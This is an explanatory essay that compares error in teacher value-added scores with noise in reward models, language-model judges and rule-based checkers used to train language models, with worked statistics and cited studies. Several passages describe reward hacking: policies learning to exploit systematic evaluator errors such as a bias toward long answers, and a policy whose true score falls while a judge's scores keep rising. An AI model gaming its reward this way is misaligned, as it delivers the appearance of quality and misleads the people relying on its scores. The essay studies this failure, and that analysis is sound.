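# Reward model noise compared with error in teacher value-added scores

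## How teachers and AI outputs come to be scored

A value-added score is an estimate of how much a teacher raised students' test scores beyond what the students' earlier scores and background predict. In the 2010s most US states required school districts to count some measure of student progress when rating teachers, and value-added scores became the most disputed of those measures. Economists, statisticians, unions and judges argued over how much of a score came from the teaching and how much from luck, the makeup of the class or drilling for the test.

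AI developers now have a similar problem when they train language models. They attach a numerical reward to each output and adjust the model to increase its reward. People cannot grade millions of outputs, so developers use an *evaluator*, which may be a reward model trained on human preferences, a second language model acting as judge, or a rule-based checker. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule for producing outputs. Both fields use a number in place of a *target* that nobody can measure directly, whether good teaching or a correct and helpful answer, and people act on that number despite its error.

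### A value-added score for one class

Most value-added scores come out of a regression, a formula that statisticians fit to past data in order to predict one quantity from others. The standard version in the review by Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), *Value-Added Modeling*, comes down to this:

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 X_{it} + \beta_3 S_{it} + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{it}$$

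$Y_{it}$ is the test score of student $i$ at the end of year $t$, and $Y_{i,t-1}$ is that student's score a year earlier. $X$ represents student characteristics, such as language status or eligibility for free lunch, and $S$ represents class and school characteristics. $\theta_j$ is the effect of teacher $j$, which is the value-added score, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation in scores that the other terms don't explain.

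The earlier score contributes most to the prediction. It roughly stands in for everything that shaped the student before the school year began, including previous teachers, family and ability. Koedel and colleagues report that its coefficient, $\beta_1$, is typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so a student who scored ten points above average last year can expect to score six to eight points above average this year.

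Suppose a test has a statewide average of 50 in both years, set $\beta_1$ at 0.7, and leave out $X$ and $S$. The prediction for each student is then 15 plus 0.7 times last year's score. An invented class of five might look like this:

| Student | Last year | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 43 | 48 | +5 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| C | 60 | 57 | 62 | +5 |
| D | 60 | 57 | 60 | +3 |
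| E | 70 | 64 | 62 | −2 |

The differences sum to 10. Their average, +2 points, is the teacher's value-added score.

If student A had slept badly and scored 38, the teacher's score would have been 0. In a class of 25, the same drop in A's score would have lowered the teacher's score by 0.4 points. The score also depends on the formula. Some researchers use a gain-score model, which fixes $\beta_1$ at 1 and here predicts that every student will repeat last year's score. The five gains are then +8, −1, +2, 0 and −8, and the teacher's score falls to +0.2. It falls because this class started above the state average, and a gain-score model doesn't account for the usual slide of high scorers back towards the middle.

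The two-step method first predicts students' scores, then averages what the prediction leaves unexplained for each teacher. The one-step method estimates the teacher effects and all the other coefficients together. When strong teachers tend to work with advantaged students, the two-step method can credit part of the teachers' skill to the students' advantages, while the one-step method risks correcting too little for those advantages. Koedel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, and the data alone are not enough to decide which method to prefer.

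They also split the error in a teacher's estimate into parts. One part, *chance error*, is the average of everything accidental that happened to the students, such as student A's bad night. It is unrelated to any feature of the teacher or the class, and it averages out as the number of students grows. The other parts, which come from the school and from lasting student traits that the control variables miss, are *systematic error*. A teacher who gets the same kind of class every year gets the same error every year, so averaging does not remove it.

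The regression's theoretical basis is shaky. Sass, Semykina and Harris, whose work the review discusses, tested the conditions under which such a formula would follow from a full account of how children accumulate learning, and several common versions failed. One reason for doubt is that parents may respond to a weak teacher by hiring a tutor, whose work then raises the teacher's score. A formula with false assumptions can still sort teachers roughly correctly, as Sass and colleagues pointed out, but evidence is needed to show whether it does.

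### From Tennessee to 43 states, and part of the way back

The economist Eric Hanushek introduced the idea of judging teachers by their students' gains to the research literature in 1971, and Richard Murnane also studied it that decade. William Sanders, a statistician with training in animal genetics, turned it into a working system for Tennessee's schools in the 1990s. The software company SAS then sold a version called the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which Houston teachers later challenged in court.

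Value-added scores appealed to politicians because existing teacher evaluations were poor. In 2009 The New Teacher Project, a nonprofit, published *The Widget Effect*, a report whose title refers to the treatment of teachers as interchangeable parts. Taylor (2026) writes in *The Lasting Benefits of Tougher Tenure Rules* that the earlier evaluations were infrequent, left out student learning, and rated virtually every teacher good or great. A rating that hardly varies between teachers can be perfectly stable from year to year and still carry almost no information. Critics of value-added scores have to compare them with these earlier ratings.

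Federal incentives led more states to use student achievement in teacher evaluation. The Race to the Top grants of 2009 rewarded states for adopting performance-based evaluation. The No Child Left Behind law required every student to reach grade level by 2014, and from 2011 the Department of Education offered relief from it to states that tied teacher evaluation to student achievement. The number of states using student-growth data in evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 at the end of 2015, according to Education Week (2017), which cited counts by the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), a research and advocacy group that favours such measures.

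Many of these laws were weaker than their sponsors claimed. Of the 30 states that made student growth at least a significant factor in teacher evaluations, only Indiana and Kentucky had clear policies requiring teachers to meet specific growth standards for an effective rating, according to NCTQ findings reported in Spaces4Learning's *Despite Reforms, Most States Allow Teachers to Earn Effective Ratings* (2017). NCTQ's president, Kate Walsh, blamed "giant loopholes" that state education agencies had written into the scoring.

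Tennessee went further than most states. From the 2011–12 school year it rated teachers annually on three measures, including classroom observations and a value-added score, and new teachers could earn tenure only after five years and with above-expectations ratings in the last two. Taylor compared teachers before and after the change. The new evaluations alone were associated with a rise in value-added of 2.4 percent of a standard deviation of student scores (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). For teachers who had yet to earn tenure, the rise was 4.7 percent. These gains are modest, and because value-added also counted toward the ratings, they cannot by themselves rule out that teachers had learned to target the measure. A working paper from the Annenberg Institute, which NCTQ's *State of the States 2022* (2022) discusses, found that state reforms nationwide had not, as a whole,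 produced the hoped-for student outcomes, though some places did much better than the average.

In April 2014, when the laws were in force and the disputes were at their height, the American Statistical Association, the main professional body of US statisticians, published its *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment*. The Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* reads the statement as an account of the models' strengths and weaknesses, and the text supports that reading, although the statement is often cited as a condemnation.

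The American Statistical Association notes in its statement on value-added models that most studies attribute between 1 and 14 percent of the variability in test scores to teachers, but that this does not mean teachers have little effect. If teachers account for 1 percent of the variance, a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises a student's score by 0.1 student standard deviations. At 14 percent, the gain is 0.37, which is a great deal for one year. The small share still makes a teacher's contribution hard to measure, because it has to be separated from other influences that are much larger in total.

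The statement also warned that value-added scores have large standard errors (the usual measure of an estimate's imprecision) even with several years of data, and that these errors make rankings unstable. More years of data reduce the imprecision, but they don't correct a score that is too low because of the kind of students a teacher has, since that bias recurs every year.

The association also cited evidence in favor of value-added scores from a few studies that had assigned teachers to classes at random, which removes the effect of who gets which students. Teachers with higher earlier scores still tended to have students with higher gains afterwards, although the correlations were generally below 0.5. Even a perfect measure of teaching would have had a correlation well below 1, because the later gains are themselves noisy results from particular classes. A more serious concern than the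 low correlations is that the studies took place in districts where little depended on the scores. The association asked that scores always come with a measure of their precision, but it did not tell states to stop using them. In November 2015 the American Educational Research Association published its own statement on the technical limits of the models, addressed to anyone using or considering them (AERA, 2015).

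The Every Student Succeeds Act of December 2015 removed the federal pressure by leaving teacher evaluation to the states. In *Putting teacher evaluation systems on the map*, Close, Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2020) found from a survey of state education departments that the use of growth and value-added models had declined. Some officials thought the stakes made the data less useful. Education Week (2019) quoted Thomas Tomberlin of North Carolina's education department as saying that teachers were too worried about losing their jobs to use growth data for improvement.

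The number of states requiring student growth measures in teacher evaluations fell from 43 in 2015 to 34 in 2019 and 30 in 2022. Other states kept the requirement but reduced its weight. Colorado cut it from 50 to 30 percent of a teacher's rating, according to Chalkbeat's *Illinois poised to end mandate that educator evaluations include student test scores* (2025). New York ended its test-score requirement in June 2024, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill letting districts and their unions design evaluations, Newsday reported. The New York State Education Department lets districts keep their old plans until 2032. In Illinois, growth data became optional on July 1, 2025, under the school code as it stands in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2913*. New York and Illinois are both among the 30 states in NCTQ's *Do states require student growth data to be included in teacher evaluations?*,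 so removing them leaves 28, not counting any other changes since 2022.

Even that figure overstates how widely value-added scores are used, because a "growth measure" can be a district's own test or a learning objective that a teacher and principal agree on in the autumn. According to NCTQ, only 23 states required or explicitly allowed data from statewide tests in 2022.

### Reward models, judges and checkers

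A reward model begins with people choosing between answers. Picking the better of two answers is easier and faster than writing an ideal response to every prompt, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single right response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such choices. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

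To turn choices into numbers, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has an unobserved quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the gap between the two:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

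The chance is 50 percent with no gap, 73 percent with a gap of 1, and 88 percent with a gap of 2. Developers fit the reward model by searching for the function $r$ that makes people's observed choices most probable. In practice, they take a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number. They then train the whole model on the comparisons.

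A reward model predicts preferences only from the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves its predictions unchanged. Value-added scores are also relative, because they measure each teacher's effect against other teachers' effects. Neither scale has a zero point that marks acceptable work, and if every teacher in a state improved equally, their scores would stay the same.

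The South African example also shows how systematic error arises. The preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the preference label does not record which of these qualities led the user to choose it. Over thousands of comparisons, any feature that tends to accompany winning answers can gain weight in the reward model, whether or not it was the reason they won. If length is such a feature, long answers receive too much reward. If a policy can learn to write at length to collect that reward, the error is an *exploitable error*, meaning a systematic error in favour of the scored party that the party can learn to trigger.

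Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that high-reward answers become more probable. Liu and colleagues write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi$. The second is a penalty, with strength $\tau$, for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies' probabilities are. Because the reward model is imperfect, a policy trained without the penalty can drift toward poor answers that earn high reward, a failure called overoptimization.

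Developers sometimes use a language-model judge or a rule-based checker instead of training a separate reward model. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the answer with written grading instructions, and returns a mark or picks the better of two answers. The developer does not have to collect new human comparisons and can change the standard by rewriting the instructions, but the judge keeps the biases it acquired in its own training. A rule-based checker is simpler. It compares a final answer in mathematics with a stored solution, or runs a program against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It has no preferences that an output could exploit, but it can make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a bad output that the checker accepts, such as a program that passes the tests but fails on other inputs. A *false negative* is a good output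 that it rejects, such as a correct answer in an unexpected format.

Whatever the evaluator, the training algorithm needs to know whether a score is high or low *for that prompt*. Half marks on a very hard problem may be excellent. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for training on human feedback, trains an additional model to predict the reward and works with the difference between the actual and the predicted reward. That is close kin to the value-added regression, with its predicted and actual test scores. Zhihong Shao and colleagues, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), replaced the prediction with a direct comparison. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy write a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores all of them, and gives each answer an *advantage*:

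$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the checker mistakenly accepts one wrong answer, that answer's advantage rises to +1.29, so training reinforces it. The advantage of each correct answer falls to +1.29, so training reinforces them less, because they stand out less from the group. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

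A value-added model has to estimate what a teacher's students would have scored with a different teacher, and its control variables may leave out something important. GRPO avoids this problem by comparing a group of answers to the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty cancels out without being modelled. Comparing answers within the group does not remove errors tied to the answers themselves, such as a reward for length.

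### Measuring what nobody can observe

Before reward models became common, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach put value-added scores and other automated scoring into one framework in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). The framework starts with constructs, which are things people care about but cannot observe, such as socioeconomic status, the risk that a defendant will reoffend, or teacher effectiveness. Putting a number on a construct requires a measurement model, a set of assumptions that links the construct to things people can observe. Problems arise when people forget those assumptions and treat the number as the construct itself.

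In the version of EVAAS for tests that students take in consecutive grades, a student's score equals the district average, plus the effects of the current teacher and all earlier ones, each weighted by that teacher's share of the instruction, plus random error. The model's largest assumption is that test scores capture teacher effectiveness completely. Another is that nothing apart from teachers systematically moves a student away from the average. The model has no term for family circumstances, whereas the regression that Koedel and colleagues describe can include at least some of them.

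The Bradley-Terry formula fits the same description, although reward models are not among the five examples Jacobs and Wallach work through. The construct is the quality of an answer, and the observable is a person's choice. The formula links them by assuming that an answer's chance of being chosen depends only on the gap in quality between the two answers. It also assumes that there is a single quality to find. If half the raters want brevity and half want detail, a single fitted reward is a compromise that may suit neither half. Jacobs and Wallach regard such disagreements as disputes about values, and object when people treat them as technical disputes over formulas. The same applies to whether good teaching means high scores or curious children.

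Jacobs and Wallach's framework also separates failures of reliability from failures of validity. *Reliability* is consistency, defined for scores as the share of the variation that reflects real differences, from 0 to 1. *Validity* is whether the number captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach use height to show how errors behave. Someone who measures a person many times with an accurate ruler gets slightly different readings, and their average approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. If a man adds five centimetres to every profile he writes, his error is consistent, so averaging the profiles will not remove it. He also chose the error because it benefits him, which makes his profile a fair example of an exploitable error.

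Researchers in both fields commonly estimate reliability by checking whether repeated scores agree, and a stable systematic error makes them agree more. A value-added model that underrates teachers of gifted students every year, or a reward model that overrates long answers every time, can look more reliable by this measure because of its bias.

The parts of the two scoring systems line up as follows:

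| | Teachers | AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Scored party | A teacher | A policy, through its outputs |
| Target | Good teaching | A correct and helpful answer |
| Proxy | Test scores above prediction | Predicted human preference, a judge's verdict or a passed check |
| Data per score | One or a few years of classes | Usually one output, scored once |
| Use | Ratings, tenure, pay, dismissal | Adjusting the policy, choosing among outputs, ranking models |

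Despite their similarities, teacher scores and AI rewards differ in two ways that affect almost every comparison between the fields. First, a teacher is judged on a few classes, so chance error in a single year's score can lead to dismissal before later scores can correct it. A policy is adjusted over very many scored outputs, so chance errors in individual rewards largely cancel, while a systematic error pushes the policy in the same direction at every step. Second, a reward changes the policy directly, so errors in the reward also affect the policy. A value-added score, as the American Statistical Association observed, contains no information on how to teach better, and the teacher has to work that out.

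## Chance error and how much of a score it makes up

One year's value-added score mixes the teacher's lasting effect with that year's luck. Some of the luck affects individual students, such as a bad night's sleep, and some affects the whole class, such as roadworks outside on test day.

Statisticians express reliability, the share of the variation that reflects real differences, in variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation), because the variances of independent causes add up. For a score averaged over $n$ years, with $m$ students in each,

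$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \dfrac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_c^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_s^2}{m}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_\theta$ is the spread of teachers' true lasting effects, $\sigma_c$ is the typical size of a class-wide shock, and $\sigma_s$ is the spread of individual students' scores around their predictions.

In an invented example, measured in standard deviations of student scores, true teacher effects have a spread of 0.15, student residuals 0.5 and class-wide shocks 0.1. Each class has 25 students. True differences contribute 0.15², or 0.0225, to the variance of the teachers' scores. Student residuals contribute 0.5²/25 and the shock contributes 0.1², which are both 0.01. Reliability is therefore 0.0225/0.0425, or 0.53. Averaging three years cuts the noise variance to a third and raises reliability to 0.77. Reaching 0.90 takes eight years. Larger classes help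 less than extra years because all the students in a class share the same shock. With 100 students in a class, one-year reliability would be 0.64, and no class size could raise it above 0.69.

The chance error in a one-year score here has a standard deviation of 0.14, almost as large as the true spread among teachers. An average teacher has about a one-in-seven chance of scoring like someone a standard deviation better, and the same chance of scoring like someone a standard deviation worse.

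### How much teachers' scores move from year to year

If chance errors in one year are unrelated to those in the next, the correlation between two years' scores estimates their reliability. In *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009) calculated this correlation for mathematics teachers in five large Florida school districts between 2000–01 and 2004–05, excluding teachers with fewer than 15 tested students. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary school teachers and from 0.3 to 0.7 for middle school teachers, who usually teach several classes and so have more students. Productivity measures in other occupations are about as stable.

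The invented example's reliability of 0.53 is therefore slightly above the range for elementary teachers. If a teacher's score has a reliability of 0.3 with one year of data, three years raise it to only 0.56.

McCaffrey and colleagues then estimated that noise in student test scores made up 30 to 60 percent of the variation. Lasting differences between teachers accounted for about half of what remained in elementary school and 70 percent in middle school. The rest was change from year to year. The data could not separate its possible causes, which include real changes in a teacher's performance, the chemistry of a class, a disruptive student, or a lucky match between the lessons and the test questions. Changes in teachers' experience, degrees and training explained less than 1 percent of this yearly change in elementary school and 2 to 7 percent in middle school.

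When a teacher actually teaches better than usual for one year, whether the effect on their score counts as error depends on how the district uses the score. A bonus for that year's work should reward the improvement, but a tenure decision relies on a forecast of the next twenty years, so a temporary improvement counts as noise.

These correlations also affect rankings. If reliability is 0.3, McCaffrey and colleagues calculate that 32 percent of the teachers in the bottom fifth one year will be there again the next, while 10 percent will be in the top fifth. At 0.7, 56 percent stay at the bottom and 1 percent reach the top. A noisy score can still be useful to a district. If a district gives tenure only to teachers who score above some cut-off, the fraction it gets of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge is the square root of the reliability. That fraction is 55 percent at a reliability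 of 0.3 and 73 percent at 0.53.

Dan Goldhaber and Michael Hansen found similar figures for elementary teachers in North Carolina, with year-to-year correlations of about 0.3 in reading and 0.5 in mathematics. In *Is It Just a Bad Class?* (2013), they extended the work to a ten-year panel. They rejected the idea that a teacher's performance is completely stable, but found that part of it persisted across the decade. Old scores are therefore still somewhat useful as evidence, but less so than a model with a fixed teacher effect would imply.

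In *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang estimated how often this sort of noise would cause errors when upper-elementary teachers are compared with the average. The error rate would be about 35 percent with one year of data and 25 percent with three, so tripling the data would remove less than a third of the errors.

The risk is greatest for teachers near the average. With the invented values above, a teacher whose true effect is 0.05 below average would have a 36 percent chance of scoring above average with one year of data, and a 27 percent chance with three. For a teacher 0.30 below average, the one-year chance is under 2 percent. Most mistakes therefore involve teachers whose differences matter least, unless a cut-off falls in the middle of the distribution.

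The best-known example of chance error in value-added scores comes from *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (2021), by Marianne Bitler and colleagues. They ran standard value-added models on data from New York City, but used students' height as the outcome instead of test scores. Teachers do not make children taller, yet their apparent "effects" on height varied nearly as much as their effects on mathematics and reading. The researchers found that the height effects were mostly noise, rather than bias from some teachers regularly getting children who were about to grow.

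In the invented example, one-year estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.14 even if no teacher had any effect, compared with 0.21 when the true spread of teacher effects is 0.15. The spread of raw estimates is therefore a poor guide to how much teachers matter. A better check is whether the same teachers score high again in another year, since pure noise gives a correlation near zero. The height results are a reason not to use raw one-year estimates, but they don't invalidate the Florida correlations, which are well above zero. Some of that persistence may come from stable bias, however.

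### Disagreement among labellers and repeat runs of a judge

Chance error enters a reward model through the people who label its training data. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their labellers agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had chosen at random.

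Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people often disagree about which of two answers is better. If the answers differ in quality by 1, each person has a 73 percent chance of picking the better one, so two people choosing independently agree only 61 percent of the time. If the gap is 2, they agree 79 percent of the time. Low agreement can therefore result from careless labelling or from a dataset with many pairs of similar quality.

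Graded labels help distinguish these cases, because a person who marks an answer "negligibly better" is reporting a close call. Some developers convert these grades into probabilities, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers are arbitrary and instead estimate the boundaries between grades from the data.

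Random mistakes on top of honest disagreement have a predictable effect. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flip by accident. A preference that people hold with probability $p$ then appears in the data with probability

$$p' = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

With 10 percent of labels flipped, an answer preferred 88 percent of the time appears to be preferred 80 percent of the time, and the reward model learns a score gap of 1.4 instead of the true 2. At that rate, the learned gap cannot exceed 2.2, however much better one answer is. The better answer still scores higher if fewer than half the labels are flipped and there are enough comparisons.

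The combined effect of all this shows up in the reward model's accuracy, the share of held-out human choices that it predicts correctly. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the same policy with reward models of 85, 75 and 65 percent accuracy. The policy trained with the 85 percent model had a net win rate (wins minus losses in head-to-head comparisons) of only 4 points against the one trained with the 75 percent model, but the policy trained with the 65 percent model was clearly worse. However, a reward model's mistakes depend on the answer, so they are not random flips.

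Language-model judges add chance error of their own. A judge usually generates its verdict by sampling, so it can mark the same answer differently on two runs. Rajarshi Haldar and Julia Hockenmaier found low agreement between repeat runs of the same judge in *Rating Roulette* (2025), with ratings close to arbitrary in the worst cases. Averaging ten runs would cut the variance of this error to a tenth but would not remove systematic error, such as a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. Lv and colleagues guarded against that tendency by having their judge, GPT-4o, compare every pair of answers twice, once in each order.

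### How random checker errors weaken the learning signal

For a rule-based checker that returns 1 or 0, the effect of random errors comes down to a single number. Let $\rho_+$ be the false-positive rate among wrong answers and $\rho_-$ the false-negative rate among correct ones, and assume that neither rate varies from answer to answer. The average rewards are then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{correct}] = 1 - \rho_-, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{wrong}] = \rho_+$$

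Training compares answers to the same prompt, so what matters is the difference between these averages:

$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$$

A perfect checker has $J = 1$. A checker that decides by coin toss has $J = 0$, and one that is wrong more often than right has a negative $J$. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20 percent of good ones, so $J$ is 0.7. In a group of eight answers with two correct, correct answers get an average reward of 0.8, wrong ones get 0.1, and the group average is 0.275. A correct answer is then 0.525 above the group average, compared with 0.75 with a perfect checker, and a wrong answer is 0.175 below it instead of 0.25. Both differences are 70 percent of what they would be with a perfect checker. GRPO, the training method introduced earlier, also divides by the spread of the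 rewards, which noise changes slightly, so the signal in this example is about 68 percent of its full size.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means over a whole training run. They let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to a prompt, and found that under GRPO it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

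where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other factor on the right is positive while $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out; when it is zero, the policy drifts; when it is negative, wrong answers take over. In the theory noise changes the rate of learning but not the final result, hence the paper's title.

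According to the equation, the last wrong answers disappear in proportion to $1/t$ rather than $1/t^2$ if the checker has any false negatives. Real training stops after a limited time, so the slower decline can mean a worse model. The equation also implies that the policy cannot improve on a prompt it never answers correctly, because there is nothing to reinforce.

When Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs, learning did turn into unlearning as $J$ passed zero, but the final scores differed among runs with positive $J$. Gupta and Joshi (2026) compare the runs at $J = 0.3$ in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors. The policy scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker.

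The test suites that developers use are probably well inside the safe region. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined suites that accept too many wrong programs but still separate right from wrong on average. In three families of models, training did not make the wrongly accepted programs more common. In two of those families, the wrongly accepted programs persisted even when training ran twice as long.

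### Training on deliberately wrong rewards

Lv and colleagues tested this tolerance by training Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the rewards for a random share of the problems, so that correct answers earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1. With 40 percent of the problems reversed, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent without noise. With 50 percent reversed, where $J$ is zero, training collapsed.

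In the same paper, the researchers rewarded the model just for using phrases such as "First, I need to", with no check on the answer, and its accuracy peaked at 70.21 percent. They conclude that the model already had most of the ability and that training mainly brought it out. On this view, the model did not learn most of its mathematics from the noisy rewards, so the experiment with nearly half the rewards wrong gives little evidence about noise in tasks where the policy has to learn something new.

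The choice of model and test also matters. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributed the surprising gains of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on MATH-500 to test problems in its training data. On newly generated calculations, correct rewards improved that model substantially, while random or wrong rewards produced small, unstable gains at best. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) disputes that contamination fully explains the gains, because models also tolerated bad rewards on other tasks they already handled well. Both explanations limit how far the 72.02 figure generalises.

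Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent of questions were wrong. At that noise level $J$ is 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found the same contrast with harsher corruption, which replaced correct reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were corrupt. Llama models often earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, a sign that they had fitted the wrong answers.

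Studies also disagree about whether scattered errors do less harm than concentrated ones. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors on single answers only to slow training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that scattered errors did more harm when they trained two models to write short Python programs. Reversing all the rewards in 10 percent of answer groups lowered the best validation score by less than a point. Corrupting 10 percent of single answers or of their individual test results lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points (Gupta and Joshi give the range as 3.0 to 4.7).

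The algebra makes this result plausible. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is

$$(1-q)A + q(-A) = (1-2q)A$$

which at 10 percent is still 80 percent of the correct signal. Nine groups in ten are untouched. When 10 percent of single answers have the wrong reward, however, 57 percent of groups of eight contain at least one error, and each error also shifts the average against which the other seven are compared. The average reward for any one answer is the same in both cases, so $J$ alone cannot predict the difference. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs and 90 test problems, and Plesner and colleagues treat the size of the difference as uncertain.

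### Why training tolerates noise that would be unfair to a teacher

A policy improved in training even when its reward was wrong 40 percent of the time, but few people would dismiss a teacher based on a score with that error rate. The argument for tolerating this much noise assumes that errors are independent of the output, that there are very many scores, and that $J$ is positive.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved a version of the argument for a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. If the errors average zero and are independent of what the policy did, the estimated direction of improvement is right on average, and the extra scatter they cause shrinks as the number of outputs grows. Averaging does not help with a bias $B$ that depends on the output. With $K$ independent outputs, the expected squared error in the direction is

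$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var} + \lVert \nabla B \rVert^2$$

The first term falls as $K$ rises, but the second, which measures how strongly the bias pulls the policy in a direction of its own, stays the same.

The independence assumption is the weakest. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics checkers in which errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. If that figure reflects shared causes of error, the eight answers provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent answers, although shared question difficulty may explain part of the correlation. In another study, a checker working without reference answers rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter. Its $J$ on the hardest problems was at most 0.51, so the policy received a weak signal on the problems where it had the most to learn.

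Plesner and colleagues also replaced the program tests with a language-model judge, whose errors naturally depend on the program. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.900 with real tests, and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. This pattern is typical of a policy learning to trigger its evaluator's errors, though the experiment did not establish the cause.

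AI training has the advantage of many more scores. In the run that reached 72.02 percent, Lv and colleagues used batches of 128 questions with four answers to each, so they scored more than 60,000 answers in the first 150 steps. A teacher has 75 student scores after three years of classes. AI developers can also choose between a few careful labels and many cheap ones. Timor and colleagues show that if doubling the price of a label halves the variance of its error, the noise from labelling is the same either way. Cheap labels on more outputs are then the better purchase, because more outputs also reduce the other randomness in training. A school district doesn't have this option, because extra scores for other teachers don't make one teacher's score more accurate.

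Checkers usually meet the condition that $J$ is positive, but with very different margins. The rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for MATH-500 and similar tests give these values:

| Checker | False positives | False negatives | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

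These figures come from fixed sets of answers, but during training the policy keeps changing the answers the checker has to grade. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker's false-positive rate rose from 32 to 83 percent as the model writing the answers got stronger. At 83 percent, $J$ is positive only if the checker accepts more than 83 percent of correct answers. Nobody has yet directly measured how much $J$ falls during training as the policy's answers change.

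Even where all three assumptions hold, the argument is about averages, and a school district could make a similar one. A tenure rule based on scores with a reliability of 0.53 captures 73 percent of the possible improvement in teaching, so students gain on average. The noise is still unfair to the particular teachers who lose their jobs by mistake. In reward model training, nobody loses a job when an answer gets the wrong reward, and the next batch can make up for the error.

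### Grading a model on a few questions

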